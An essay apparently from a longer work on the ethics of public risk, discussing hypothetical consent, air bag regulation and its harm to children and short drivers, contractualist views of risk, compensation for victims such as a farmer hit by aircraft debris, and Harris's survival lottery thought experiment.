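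He accepts every step except the last. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biological fact is often better explained by the substance's solubility than by its particular structure, because any of the other structures would have had the same effect. Consent can work in the same way. The woman might have agreed out of fear of death, out of love for her family or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed, not why.

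This reply works better for some imagined conditions than for others. Imagining that she had been conscious leaves her reasons up to her, but imagining that she had been rational may already restrict her to good reasons, and then it's hard to see what her consent adds to them. Posner's argument about drivers has the same problem, since he infers their consent from their expected gain alone and could just as well have cited the gain.

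To find out what imagined consent contributes, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need blood. One is a Christian Scientist, whose faith, as Enoch describes it, forbids transfusions. The other is terrified of needles. We can suppose that survival would be equally good for both and both would have refused if awake. Enoch has no doubt that a doctor may treat the man who fears needles. He isn't sure whether it would be wrong to treat the Christian Scientist, but he is sure that it's more troubling.

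Enoch's explanation is that the believer's refusal comes from a commitment she endorses and builds her life around, while the man would be happy to get rid of his fear. The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what we want from what we want to want. Going against the believer's commitment is a kind of assault on who she is. On this view, hypothetical consent matters when the imagined conditions bring out commitments that deep and exclude wishes the person would disown. Asking what the two would want if they were rational doesn't help, because we can suppose that a rational version of each would have lost the faith or the fear. Asking how they would feel afterwards doesn't help either, since the believer might be glad to be alive without having done anything her religion prohibits.

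A critic might say that the commitments now explain the whole verdict and hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch answers with the case of a weak-willed believer, who is as devout as anyone but would have begged for the transfusion at the point of death. If the man is unconscious, his commitments count against giving him blood and his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch isn't certain what to do, but the case seems to him different from that of either a steadfast believer or someone without the faith, which suggests that both considerations have some weight. He also says he no longer much cares which of the two prevails, because a defender of hypothetical consent gets most of what they wanted either way.

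For public rules, the most important part of the account is its limit. Imagined consent can show that a decision fits someone's deep commitments, but not that the person made the decision. Enoch separates two reasons for caring about consent. *Nonalienation* is being able to live in line with one's deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is the right to have the last word on certain matters. If his daughter keeps the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but if he insists, she should pass it, because the decision is his.

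### Three residents

Suppose a man called Omar is in a coma at the city hospital, which mixes his liquid food with river water. Nobody can ask him anything, so for now the concern about having the last word hardly arises. The remaining question is whether treated water goes against something he holds dear. If his family knows of no objection, the hospital can reasonably say that he would have agreed. If he belongs to Ruth's religion, the hospital has a reason to find other water for him that it doesn't have for the man in the next bed, although both gain equally from the disinfectant. Hypothetical consent therefore adds something to the argument from benefit, and in this case it counts against the rule.

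It also shows that imagined consent can add little for someone with no commitments yet. A baby in the same ward has interests but no view of life to go against. The same is true of the youngest children in Frick's vaccination case. A doctor who says that such a child would have agreed to vaccine 2 is only repeating that the vaccine was a good bet.

Ruth was awake and living at a known address, and the council never asked her. Suppose, this time, that she had no religious objection and that everyone who knew her is certain she would have said yes. The council's decision would then have fitted her values, but she would still have had no part in it. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Being sure that someone would agree doesn't always excuse us from asking. It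 may when the stakes are trivial, as when we touch a sleeping passenger's arm at the last stop, or when there's no time to ask. But a council that spends months planning a waterworks has time for a public hearing or a vote.

Ruth's neighbour Esther did get asked, and she wrote back to refuse. Her refusal might rest on a mistake, and Enoch allows that we may sometimes act against such a refusal. Suppose a stranger is about to step onto a bridge that will collapse, and we share no language with them. We may hold them back, because they would have changed their plans had they known. That permission depends on there being no time to explain, but the council can send Esther the figures.

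If she reads them and still refuses, her imagined consent doesn't count. The real Esther has refused, even if the council claims that she would have agreed had she been calmer or reasoned from behind a veil. Enoch finds it "entirely ludicrous" to tell the losers of a real political dispute that their liberty is intact because their own deeper commitments favour the policy. He grants that it would count in favour of a dictator's decrees if they happened to suit everyone's deep commitments, but says the dictator would still be a dictator. He concludes that no theory can base a government's authority on hypothetical consent.

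Esther's refusal does not by itself give her the right to stop the disinfectant. Everyone drinks from the same river, so if her refusal decided the matter, her neighbours would have to live with a risk of 30 in a million that they had not agreed to either. The council may be right to overrule her, but it has to justify the decision by the lives the disinfectant saves and the fairness of the vote, and admit that it acted against her will. A vaccine is different because each person can usually decline it. If Esther refuses an injection that would mainly protect herself, the fact that she would have agreed under better conditions does not permit a doctor to give it to her anyway.

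## Check the groups that bear more risk than they gain

The stronger chemical that Harsanyi's chooser would accept halves the average resident's risk of death but raises the risk for residents with kidney disease to 510 in a million. A council that looks only at the average will miss this increase. Even if the kidney patients' risk rose by four times as much, nearly 2,000 in a million, the average resident's risk would still fall slightly.

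To find such a group, the council should list every known trait that changes what a person gains from the rule or how much it endangers them. Obvious candidates include illness, age, body size, address, occupation and habits such as wearing a seat belt. The council should then divide the population by those traits and recalculate each group's prospects under the rule and under the named alternative. If any group's prospects are worse under the rule, the rule fails the everyone-benefits standard, and the council can't tell that group's members that the rule was in their interest.

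### How finely to divide people

A council that keeps dividing residents into smaller groups will always find one that loses, because it can eventually define a group as "residents who will have a fatal reaction". But that description only restates the outcome, and nobody could have used it to warn Ruth.

It is sensible to check only groups defined by a trait that somebody could discover before the rule takes effect, at a reasonable cost. This includes people with kidney disease but excludes carriers of a gene that no test can detect, although on Steuwer's view those carriers still have a full complaint. A group's small size is no reason to leave it out, since ten thousand kidney patients are owed a justification as much as a million would be.

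This check is also limited because figures for small groups are unreliable. In *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags*, a study for the US road safety agency, Kahane (1996) estimated that air bags cut drivers' risk of death by 13 percent in General Motors cars, 10 percent in Chryslers, 8 percent in Fords and only 3 percent in imports. With a larger set of crashes, the estimates became 10, 11, 9 and 9 percent, so the poor result for imports was probably due to chance.

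Some uncertain harms should also be taken seriously. For drivers aged 70 or older, Kahane's best estimate was a 1.5 percent reduction in deaths, but the true effect could plausibly have ranged from a 12 percent increase to a 15 percent reduction. Older drivers might have gained as much as younger ones, or they might have been harmed. A physical explanation helps identify which uncertain results deserve attention, and there was a good one here because older people's bodies withstand less force.

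The council must also group people by the trait that causes the danger. Many short drivers feared air bags, but the danger came from sitting too close. NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) cites a survey in which only about 5 percent of female drivers usually sat within 10 inches of the air bag. When researchers asked 13 short women to move back in a dozen vehicles, ten could sit at least 10 inches away in every vehicle, and the other three could always sit at least 9 inches away. Grouping drivers by height alone would have put the few who were in danger together with many who were not.

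### Air bags and children in the front seat

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, began phasing in automatic protection for people in the front seats of cars in the 1987 model year. Manufacturers could install air bags or belts that fastened themselves. In 1991 Congress required air bags for both the driver and the front passenger in all new cars from September 1997 and all new light trucks a year later.

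An air bag has to inflate within a fraction of a second, and it pushes hardest in the first two or three inches after it bursts through its cover. Someone sitting well back meets a cushion that is already almost full. A child without a belt slides forward when the driver brakes and may be against the dashboard when the bag comes out. A rear-facing infant seat places a baby's head close to the dashboard from the start.

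Air bags always saved many more people than they killed. The figures below for November 1996 come from NHTSA, and the later ones come from its 1997 rule on switches and its *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). The counts of lives saved are estimates, while investigators confirmed each death individually.

| Total up to | Lives saved | Children killed | Drivers killed | Adult passengers killed |
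|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 1,664 | 31 | 19 | 1 |
| November 1997 | 2,620 | 49 | 35 | 3 |
| January 2009 | 28,244 | 191 | 92 | 13 |

The people air bags killed in the front seats came disproportionately from a few groups. Of the 31 children in the first row, nine were infants in rear-facing seats and 18 wore no restraint. Only two were wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt. Ten of the 19 drivers were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches, and ten of the 19 were unbelted. Of the 92 drivers killed by 2009, 33 were women of that height or shorter, and 58 were unbelted.

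Kahane's analysis found that passenger air bags cut deaths among front-seat passengers of all ages by 12 percent but raised the risk for children. It compared cars that had air bags on both sides with cars that had one only for the driver, and used the deaths of the accompanying drivers to adjust for crash severity. Where only the driver had an air bag, 74 children aged 12 or under died for every 110 drivers who died. With air bags on both sides, 38 children died for every 30 drivers. Children's risk of death, relative to the drivers', was therefore 88 percent higher in cars with passenger air bags.

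Kahane's preferred method, which used many more crashes, showed an increase of only 28 percent, which was not statistically significant. The figures alone would not have proved that air bags were killing children. But by July 1996 investigators had examined 22 low-severity crashes in which a child appeared to have died of injuries from the air bag. The risk rose for children up to about age 10, while teenagers clearly benefited. Because far more teenagers and adults than children rode in front, their gains, in Kahane's words, "statistically eclipse" the children's losses.

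### When the air bag rule passed

Before the agency issued its standard in 1984, manufacturers had raised concerns about the danger to people who were out of position when an air bag went off. The agency answered that manufacturers could choose among several remedies, such as two-stage inflators, which General Motors had used in about 10,000 cars in the 1970s. But the standard did not require any of them, and most manufacturers installed air bags that inflated with the same force in every crash. In *Statement on NHTSA's AirBag Rule*, Claybrook (1997), speaking for the consumer group Public Citizen, blamed manufacturers who had chosen seriously flawed designs. That is a fair complaint, but the agency's standard had allowed those designs.

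The passenger air bag was worse than no air bag from the beginning for infants who rode in front in rear-facing child seats. NHTSA was warning parents about child seats in cars with air bags in 1991, the year Congress made air bags compulsory, so officials already knew enough to see that the rule would leave these infants worse off. The evidence about older children came later. NHTSA's 2010 review, *Special Crash Investigations*, dates the first confirmed death of a child to 1993. Five more followed in 1994 and eight in 1995, when the agency issued another warning. By the summer of 1996 at the latest, officials could not truthfully say that the passenger air bag improved the prospects of young children who rode in front.

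In November 1996 the agency estimated that if every car and light truck had the air bags of the time and nobody changed their habits, passenger air bags would save 714 people aged 13 or over and kill 128 children each year. A defender could point out that children grow up, and that over a whole life, on those figures, a passenger air bag is more than five times as likely to save someone as to kill them in childhood. Even a newborn therefore has better prospects with the rule.

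That is a reasonable way to compare the rule with having no passenger air bags, but it does little to justify the air bags that manufacturers installed. An air bag that stayed off whenever a child sat in front of it would have spared children the risk and still protected them once they grew up. The children of 1996 would also do most of their driving in later cars, so they did not need to ride with that year's air bags to benefit from better ones as adults.

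A child should not lose protection because a parent missed a warning. The agency rightly told parents to remove the danger by putting children in the back seat, and children who always rode there lost nothing. An official can reasonably hold an adult driver partly responsible for not wearing a belt, but a four-year-old does not decide where to sit or whether to buckle up. About seven in ten of the people air bags had saved by November 1997 were unbelted, so some of the benefit that officials set against the children's deaths went to adults who could have protected themselves.

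The rule is easier to justify for small adults. Air bags had saved about 1,500 drivers by November 1996 and killed ten short women. If even one in 100 of the drivers saved was a short woman, air bags had saved 15 short women, more than they had killed. Crash tests with small female dummies also showed that an air bag could give significant protection with the seat all the way forward. The rule therefore probably made short women as a group safer throughout the 1990s, though it may well have added more risk than it removed for the few who could not avoid sitting within a few inches of the steering wheel.

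The repairs came in stages. In March 1997 the agency allowed a different crash test so that manufacturers could weaken air bags quickly. Peak pressure in the redesigned air bags of 1998 and 1999 was 13 to 16 percent lower than in earlier ones, and the pressure rose 24 to 30 percent more slowly. The new air bags were less dangerous, but most still inflated with the same force regardless of who was in the seat.

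From January 1998, owners of existing cars could have a switch fitted to turn off the air bag if the agency approved. They had to certify that they or someone who used the car belonged to a group at risk, such as people who had to carry an infant in front. This option made the air bag acceptable for a family that knew about the danger and used the switch properly, but it did not protect a child whose parents had never heard of it.

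In 2000, the agency required air bags that posed less danger to small adults and children. Manufacturers could meet the standard with sensors that keep an air bag from inflating when a child is in the seat, or by adjusting inflation to the severity of the crash. They phased these designs in from the 2003 model year, and every new light vehicle had to comply by September 2007. By the end of 2008, investigators had not confirmed any deaths of children from air bags in low- or moderate-severity crashes of cars certified to that standard, so the air bag rule now passed this check for children in new cars.

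Air bags killed 32 children in 1998 and one in 2008. Deaths fell partly because air bags were better designed, but also because fewer young children rode in front. In crash records from three states, the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001, and their deaths from air bags fell by about two-thirds nationally. Among children aged 8 to 12, both the share riding in front and the number of air bag deaths barely changed.

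### One trapped miner against a hundred others

Sensors eventually made it possible to protect both children and adults, but a car already on the road in 1996 usually had neither a sensor nor a switch. Leaving its passenger air bag connected made adults safer but put children at greater risk. Someone who adds up lives would leave it connected, because 714 is more than 128. Someone who compares complaints one at a time would weigh one child's extra risk against one adult's reduced risk, however many adults there are. If both start with a similar risk, a rise of even 28 percent for the child outweighs a fall of about 13 percent for the adult.

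A group can also lose without having the strongest complaint. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling debris. Air travel fails the everyone-benefits standard, since these people only lose by it, but ex ante contractualism still permits it because each of them faces such a small risk. A rule that fails the group-by-group check loses one defence, and we then have to compare what the losers lose with what others would give up without the rule.

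Frick's trapped miner, Gareth, whom Rüger calls Jones, is a pure example of this comparison. The money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of death for 100 others from 3 percent to 1 percent, saving two of them on average. Frick explains why the miner comes first by comparing him with one of the others, as though they were the only two people. Saving one person from certain death clearly comes before reducing another's risk by 2 percentage points. Each of the 100 has only that weaker claim, and contractualists may not add the claims together.

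Rüger thinks Jones comes first because his claim is the strongest, and that knowing who he is matters only because it lets us see this. So the argument isn't a principled reason to put known victims in general ahead of unknown ones, though it looks like one.

A variation shows how much depends on his name. Suppose the mine's owners know that one of their 101 workers is trapped but have lost the list of who went down, and that the trapped man will retire if he survives. As far as the owners can tell, each worker's risk of death is:

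- if they pay for the rescue: 100/101 × 3 percent = 2.97 percent
- if they pay for the safety work: 1/101 + 100/101 × 1 percent = 1.98 percent

Leaving the man to die would now give every worker better prospects, so Frick's view requires it. If somebody then recognises his voice, the view once again requires rescuing him.

Frick thinks that ex post contractualists must abandon Jones even when they know who he is. On their view, a miner who later dies has as strong a complaint as Jones, and two such complaints outnumber his. Frick objects to this adding across possible outcomes.

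Rüger replies that two deaths are the average. The chance of exactly two is about 27 percent and of at least two about 60 percent, so an ex post contractualist can take that uncertainty into account and might still rescue Jones. Rüger also sees nothing wrong with the kind of adding Frick describes. If the money would instead buy aspirin for miners with headaches, no one would suffer the combined pain. But when many miners each run a small risk of death, someone may lose a whole life, and that becomes more likely as the number of miners grows.

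With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Ex ante contractualism still favours Jones, and Frick accepts that it "goes too far" in doing so. At some number of expected deaths, we should let Jones die, though that number might be more or fewer than 20. Frick explains this with a further principle that takes account of the much greater loss of life.

Rüger finds this move ad hoc. Ex post contractualists could borrow the same principle wherever their own view gives an unwelcome answer. They could say, for instance, that choosing the vaccine that paralyses a leg is right in principle, but that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss to ignore. They may not need the principle for the larger mine, since at least two of the 1,000 miners would almost certainly die without the safety work.

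Rüger's deeper worry is that if another principle can take over whenever contractualism gives the wrong answer, it becomes hard to test the theory or to say what it contributes. Scanlon never claimed that contractualism covers all of morality, but he did mean it to cover what we owe to each other, and Frick adds the further principle inside that area.

Like Frick, Steuwer would add a second principle, so that enough statistical deaths could override one person's complaint. But Frick gives no number at which the priority changes, so a mine owner with 300 workers still wouldn't know whether to rescue Jones.

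### People who are already worse off

So far the comparison has depended on how much a rule changes each person's risk, not on how badly off the person already was. Suppose the council must send its lorries down either River Street or Hill Street, and the traffic would raise the yearly risk for everyone on the chosen street by 2 in a million. River Street's residents already face a risk of 60 in a million because of an old foundry, while Hill Street's residents face 20 in a million. On the simplest ex ante view, residents of the two streets have equally strong complaints.

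One reason to disagree is that the same burden may matter more to someone who already has less. Scanlon is inclined to accept this about pain and lost years of life, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument about the two boys depends on something similar. Another reason is that small risks accumulate. If ten rules each add a risk of 2 in a million and the council puts all ten burdens on River Street, its residents' risk goes up by 20 in a million, although no single decision looked serious. The residents' complaint is even stronger if the council allowed the foundry to stay, or chose River Street because the neglect had made land cheap there.

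On the other side, a Hill Street resident killed by a lorry also loses a life, and having been safer beforehand doesn't make that loss smaller. Keeping the lorries off River Street would also leave the foundry's risk unchanged, so a council that cares about River Street's residents could help them much more by cleaning up the foundry. And if Hill Street has five times as many residents, protecting the worse-off street would mean five times as many expected traffic deaths.

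John argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many, but perhaps not all, cases where saving the greater number conflicts with saving those most at risk. Someone at high risk often has the stronger claim to help simply because help can reduce their risk by more. That doesn't settle the choice between the two streets, where the lorries add the same amount to everyone's risk.

We should also avoid counting a disadvantage twice. Kidney disease makes the stronger chemical more dangerous, and the figure of 510 in a million already includes that. Similarly, Kahane reports that an adult's vulnerability to fatal injury in a car crash rises by 2 to 5 percent with each year of age. An older driver's prospect should reflect that frailty once, and any further weight has to come from how badly off the person is overall.

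If the two streets have the same number of residents, River Street's existing risk seems a good enough reason to send the lorries down Hill Street. That reason is much weaker if sending them there would cause several times as many deaths. Either way, the council should keep a running total of the risks its rules have added to each street, because checking one rule at a time won't show whether the same people keep losing.

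## Protect or compensate those who stand to lose

The council could use the stronger chemical and either supply kidney patients with other water or pay them compensation. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues that regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to end up worse off because of it. If some people could expect to lose, regulators can require stricter safety measures to protect them or redirect some of the benefits to them.

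This is almost the everyone-benefits standard, except that a person's prospects may also stay the same. Morgan-Knapp offers it as an alternative to choosing the rules with the greatest net benefit to society. President Reagan instructed US agencies to choose rules that way in 1981, and Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed the instruction.

One of Morgan-Knapp's examples is drilling for shale gas. Suppose a stronger lining for the wells costs $2 million more and prevents leaks that would do the neighbours $1 million of harm on average. An agency that adds up costs and benefits won't require it. Morgan-Knapp points out that the company's savings do nothing for the neighbours, so a standard that protects each of them will probably require safer wells. But if the company may pay the neighbours instead, it can offer them slightly more than $1 million and keep the cheaper lining. Everyone is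 then better off, but the wells are no safer than they would be under the cost-benefit agency. Protecting each neighbour leads to safer wells only if payment is impractical or money can't make up for the harm.

Protecting the kidney patients costs much less than compensating them. If bottled water costs $200 a year per patient, supplying all 10,000 costs $2 million a year, or about $2 for each of the other residents. If the patients instead drink the treated water and want $10 for every extra one-in-a-million risk of death, the council would have to pay each of them $4,800 a year, or $48 million altogether. The treatment would still cause about five more deaths among them each year.

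### A farmer under the flight path

Safety measures can't protect everyone, since something will occasionally fall off even a well-maintained plane. The Amish, a Christian community that avoids much modern technology, bear some of that risk even though they don't fly. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would judge whole sectors, such as transport, instead of single activities. Morgan-Knapp answers that the Amish probably lose from modern transport as a whole, and would therefore tax air travel and spend some of the money on things they can use, such as medical care or schools.

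Richard Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* asks what we would owe to one of these people after an accident. Among the ten million who live under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being hit, is Jeb, an Amish farmer, who loses his left arm to a piece of debris while tilling his field. He could not have seen it coming. Endörfer compares two ways of compensating people like him, on the assumption that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury:

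| | Jeb receives if the debris misses him | Jeb receives if it hits him | Expected payment per person | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone at risk | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $5 million |
| Pay only the injured | $0 | $500,000 | $0.50 | $5 million |

The two schemes have the same expected cost and give Jeb the same expected payment. After the accident, one leaves him with fifty cents and the other with enough to make him, in the philosopher Robert Nozick's phrase, "no worse off" than if the debris had missed.

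Rahul Kumar, a contractualist who accepts the ex ante view, defends commercial aviation provided that airlines take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Endörfer finds these conditions puzzling at first, because the risk to Jeb is so small that the ex ante view already permits air travel, even when nobody can pay for the injuries.

Comparing air travel with and without compensation shows why the conditions make sense. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, argues that society must compensate the victims of the risks it imposes, and that everyone who benefits from a risk should share the cost. People can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit, and this principle supports both due care and compensation. Inspecting planes makes an injury less likely, and compensation makes it less damaging. If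 passengers can provide both cheaply, Jeb can reject a rule that leaves either out. Cai sees this as a case for social insurance.

### The callousness objection

Endörfer accepts that the ex ante view can require compensation, but argues that it can't explain why Jeb should get the $500,000. Someone who cares only about the average payment has no reason to prefer one scheme in the table to the other. If the airlines offered everyone $1 instead of fifty cents, that person would prefer the dollar. The ex ante view would then imply that once Jeb has received his dollar, we owe him nothing more for his arm. Endörfer calls this the *callousness objection*.

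A defender could say that we would still have a duty to help Jeb, as we would help anyone in serious trouble when doing so takes little sacrifice. Endörfer asks how much help this duty requires. If it requires only stopping the bleeding and driving him to hospital, Jeb still has no prosthesis and no replacement for his lost income, although others could easily provide both. If it requires help worth about $500,000, then an ex post contractualist could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less.

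According to Endörfer, Cai also argues that guaranteed compensation would spare people the fear of becoming an uncompensated victim. But few people worry much about a one-in-a-million risk, and giving everyone a few more cents would probably make up for the worry.

The best reply is that insurance is valuable to people before they know whether they will need it. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, a survey of the economics of accident law, notes that most people would rather lose $10 for certain than face a 10 percent chance of losing $100. Fairly priced insurance makes such people better off beforehand, even though it doesn't raise their average wealth. On this reply, Jeb values fifty cents' worth of cover at more than fifty cents.

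Endörfer answers that Jeb would still prefer cash if the payment were somewhat larger. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose Jeb has $600,000 in savings and future earnings, the injury would be as bad for him as losing $500,000 of it, and the same percentage change in wealth always matters equally to him. He would then find the cover as good as a cash payment of $600,000 × ln(600,000 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 1,000,000, or about $1.08, where ln is the natural logarithm, so he would take $2 in cash over the cover. Paying everyone $2 would cost $20 million instead of $5 million, but if 100 million passengers shared the bill, each would pay only 20 cents instead of 5. Endörfer doubts that such a small difference gives any passenger a serious complaint, and contractualists can't add the passengers' complaints together.

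But the defender can also compare the $2 with other ways of spending the same money. For the same expected cost, the airlines could give everyone $1.50 and promise anyone injured $500,000 as well. A cautious Jeb prefers that to $2 in cash. If the airlines raise the cash to $3, he will prefer $2.50 plus the same promise, and so on. Endörfer considers a mixed scheme of this kind, but compares it with cash only for someone who is indifferent to risk. So as long as people are cautious and we compare each payment with the best use of the same money, the ex ante view can explain why the injured should receive a large sum.

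The explanation still seems incomplete, because it makes Jeb's claim depend on his attitude to risk before the accident. A neighbour who didn't mind risk would have no such claim, even if he lost the same arm and needed the same prosthesis. Most of us would help both men because of what happened to them.

Paying everyone who is exposed can still make sense. In *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, Ferretti defends it, with qualifications, in the case of pollution, where a higher chance of illness or a fall in the value of a house can worsen someone's life prospects before any illness appears. Ferretti proposes that polluters pay a levy in advance. This helps when nobody can tell which patients became ill because of the pollution, since those patients might never win a claim afterwards. Jeb's case is different because the cause of his injury is known.

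### Making sure the money arrives

A promise of compensation improves Jeb's prospects only as far as he can rely on it. If there is a 40 percent chance that nobody will pay, the expected value of the promise falls from 50 cents to 30. In many places an injured person must prove negligence to be compensated, but debris can fall from a carefully maintained plane. Morgan-Knapp therefore considers *strict liability*, under which a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. British law already applies this rule to things that fall from aircraft and injure people on the ground.

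Strict liability doesn't help victims if the company has gone bankrupt or has moved its dangerous business into a subsidiary with no money. Regulators could instead make companies pay into a victims' fund in advance, in proportion to the risks they impose. New Zealand's public scheme compensates people for accidental injuries without requiring them to sue. Arlen reports that insurance costs far less to administer than lawsuits.

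A fund large enough for the worst case might make a useful activity unaffordable, so Morgan-Knapp suggests bonds. A company might buy a $50 million bond from the regulator. If victims' claims come to $5 million, whoever holds the bond at the end gets back $45 million plus interest. The company can sell the bond before then, so it doesn't have to tie up the whole sum for years.

### Compensation and the ex post view

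Endörfer's own solution is to judge air travel ex post and pay the injured in full. The money makes up for Jeb's injury, so he no longer bears the heaviest burden. If air travel were banned, the heaviest burden would fall on the people who lost its benefits. The ex post view can therefore permit air travel and many other activities that its critics say it must forbid, provided that someone compensates the victims.

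The people who pay compensation can also object. If only a few people share the cost, or if very many are hurt, full compensation may burden the payers so heavily that they have reason to prefer a ban. Some conduct also remains wrong however much the victim is paid. In one of Endörfer's examples, a rule lets anyone aim a six-chambered gun loaded with five bullets at another person's legs and pull the trigger once, as long as they compensate the victim afterwards. People can reject that rule because of how it lets others treat them, apart from the cost of their injuries.

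In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm explains why being "no worse off" isn't enough. A bully who compensates the victim in full after each attack has only accepted a price for attacking people. Full compensation would make air travel fairer to Jeb, but it wouldn't show that he had agreed to the planes, just as Ruth's better odds didn't show that she had agreed to the disinfectant.

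Payment also tends to shift risks towards poor people. An extra $500 usually makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one, so a company can compensate for the same danger more cheaply in a poor district. Morgan-Knapp replies that the people there can't expect to end up worse off and will often gain, and that the government should deal with past injustice through its policies as a whole. The reply is fair for a single project, but if every company reasons this way, small risks add up in the poor district, as they could on River Street. Requiring the same precautions in every district before discussing payment would at least stop companies from offering money in place of precautions where people are poorest.

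### When the debris kills

If the debris kills Jeb instead of taking his arm, no payment can make him as well off as he would have been, and Endörfer counts death as a harm that nobody can compensate. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* makes the same distinction between reversible and irreversible risks. Compensation can correct an unfair reversible risk, but it "necessarily fails" for irreversible ones, so society has a responsibility to regulate those fairly beforehand.

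Morgan-Knapp replies that paying someone for a risk of death is different from paying for the death itself. People accept a slightly higher risk of dying when they drive further to save money on a purchase or fly to an interview for a better-paid job. A payment while Jeb is alive can improve his prospects in the same way. If he stands to gain nothing from the activity and would die almost at once, the payment has to come in advance. Unlike the drivers and job applicants, though, Jeb would be paid for a risk that others had chosen for him.

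A promise to support his family may also be worth something to him beforehand, which is why parents buy life insurance. His family have losses of their own. If Jeb did farm work that would cost $25,000 a year to replace, $500,000 would pay for twenty years of it. His children would not go hungry, and his wife might not have to sell the land. The money would answer much of the family's financial complaint, and it could pay for some of the other help they need, such as childcare. But it wouldn't replace a husband or father, or answer Jeb's own complaint that he lost his life.

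If Jeb has no dependants, the promise is worth little or nothing to him. A scheme that paid only injured people and bereaved families would then charge the airline $500,000 for taking his arm and nothing for killing him. To avoid making deaths cheaper for airlines than injuries, regulators could charge for every death and put the money into safety when there is no family to support. As Arlen explains, damages also serve to discourage excessive risk-taking, and a charge can do that whoever receives the money.

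On the ex ante view, flights over Jeb's farm may continue if airlines take due care, though Morgan-Knapp's standard would also require enough benefit in advance to offset his risk. On the ex post view, no payment could remove the complaint of the person who will die. Endörfer would still allow ambulances to ignore ordinary traffic rules if we expected this to kill one person and save two, by the same tie-breaker that favours the disinfectant. But the flights over Jeb should stop if the passengers would lose only the convenience of flying.

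Endörfer accepts that this is demanding, and suggests that perhaps we shouldn't route planes over homes or set speed limits that will almost certainly lead to deaths. Moving a flight path away from houses seems reasonable to require when there is empty land nearby. When there is none, the requirement is open to the familiar objection that the ex post view forbids too much.

Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, looks for a principle that would rule out the large risks behind past catastrophes without halting desirable progress, and proposes asking whether the harm could be repaired. Even if a council doesn't treat this as an absolute limit, it is a reason to spend money on preventing deaths before compensating for them. Suppose the kidney patients would each accept $100 to drink the treated water, and this would be cheaper than supplying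 them with bottled water. About five more of them would still die each year, and the council could do nothing further for those five.

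## Check how the deaths come about

The council could produce the same risks in a way that almost nobody would accept. Suppose that instead of treating the river, it draws five residents by lot each year, kills them and makes a medicine from their blood. The medicine halves the deaths from the infection. Each resident then has a 15-in-a-million risk of dying from the infection and a 5-in-a-million risk of being drawn, for a total of 20 in a million, the same as with the disinfectant. If benefit beforehand were enough to justify a rule, the council could defend this lottery to Ruth's family as easily as it defends the disinfectant.

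### The survival lottery

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the philosopher John Harris's *The Survival Lottery* (1975). Two patients, Y and Z, will die unless one gets a new heart and the other new lungs, but the hospital has no organs. Y and Z point out that killing one healthy person would save them both. They propose giving everyone a number so that doctors don't choose the victims. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and no organs were available from natural deaths, a computer would pick a suitable person at random, and doctors would kill that person for the organs. Harris thinks the scheme might save so many lives that everyone's chance of reaching old age would rise.

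Harris gives no figures, so suppose 500 of the city's million residents will die each year without an organ transplant, and each person killed can save five of them. If everyone is equally likely to fall ill and equally likely to be drawn, killing 100 people saves all 500 patients, and each resident's yearly risk of dying from organ failure or the lottery falls from 500 in a million to 100 in a million. Even if each person killed saved only two patients, the risk would fall to 250 in a million.

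Harris lets Y and Z answer the objections. People might live in fear of being drawn, but the chance of it might be smaller than their present risk of dying on the roads, which few of them fear. Y and Z also reject the objection that the patients' deaths are natural while A's would be a killing. They reply that a society that could save the patients and chooses not to is also deciding who dies. They dismiss the horror of seizing unwilling victims as "mere squeamishness", since deaths are distressing too and the lottery would mean fewer of them.

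Harris suspects that the most promising objection appeals to the right of self-defence, because few of us accept that we must give up our lives when a stranger needs our organs. Y and Z claim the same right for themselves. Their reply seems weak, because A isn't attacking anyone, and a right to fight off an attacker doesn't give Y a right to A's heart.

According to Harris (1978), another critic, J. G. Hanink, argued that Y and Z can't have A killed without intending A's death, while a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without intending theirs. Harris had already given Y and Z the reply that they only want A's organs and would be delighted if artificial ones worked as well. But even if nobody aims at A's death as such, the surgeons do aim to cut out A's heart, which would kill A.

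The patients could also hold a lottery among themselves. If five patients each had a different failing organ, killing the one with the bad heart would supply lungs, a liver, kidneys and a pancreas to the other four. If all 500 patients formed groups like this, 100 would die and 400 would live, so each resident's yearly risk would again be 100 in a million, and doctors would kill only people who were about to die. Harris considers such a scheme, but Y and Z reject it for treating their lives as less valuable than other people's. They add that under the general lottery they are not about to die, so their illness is no reason to single them out. This assumes that the general lottery is already in force. Compared with having no lottery, a draw among the patients raises each one's chance of living from zero to four in five, without harming healthy people.

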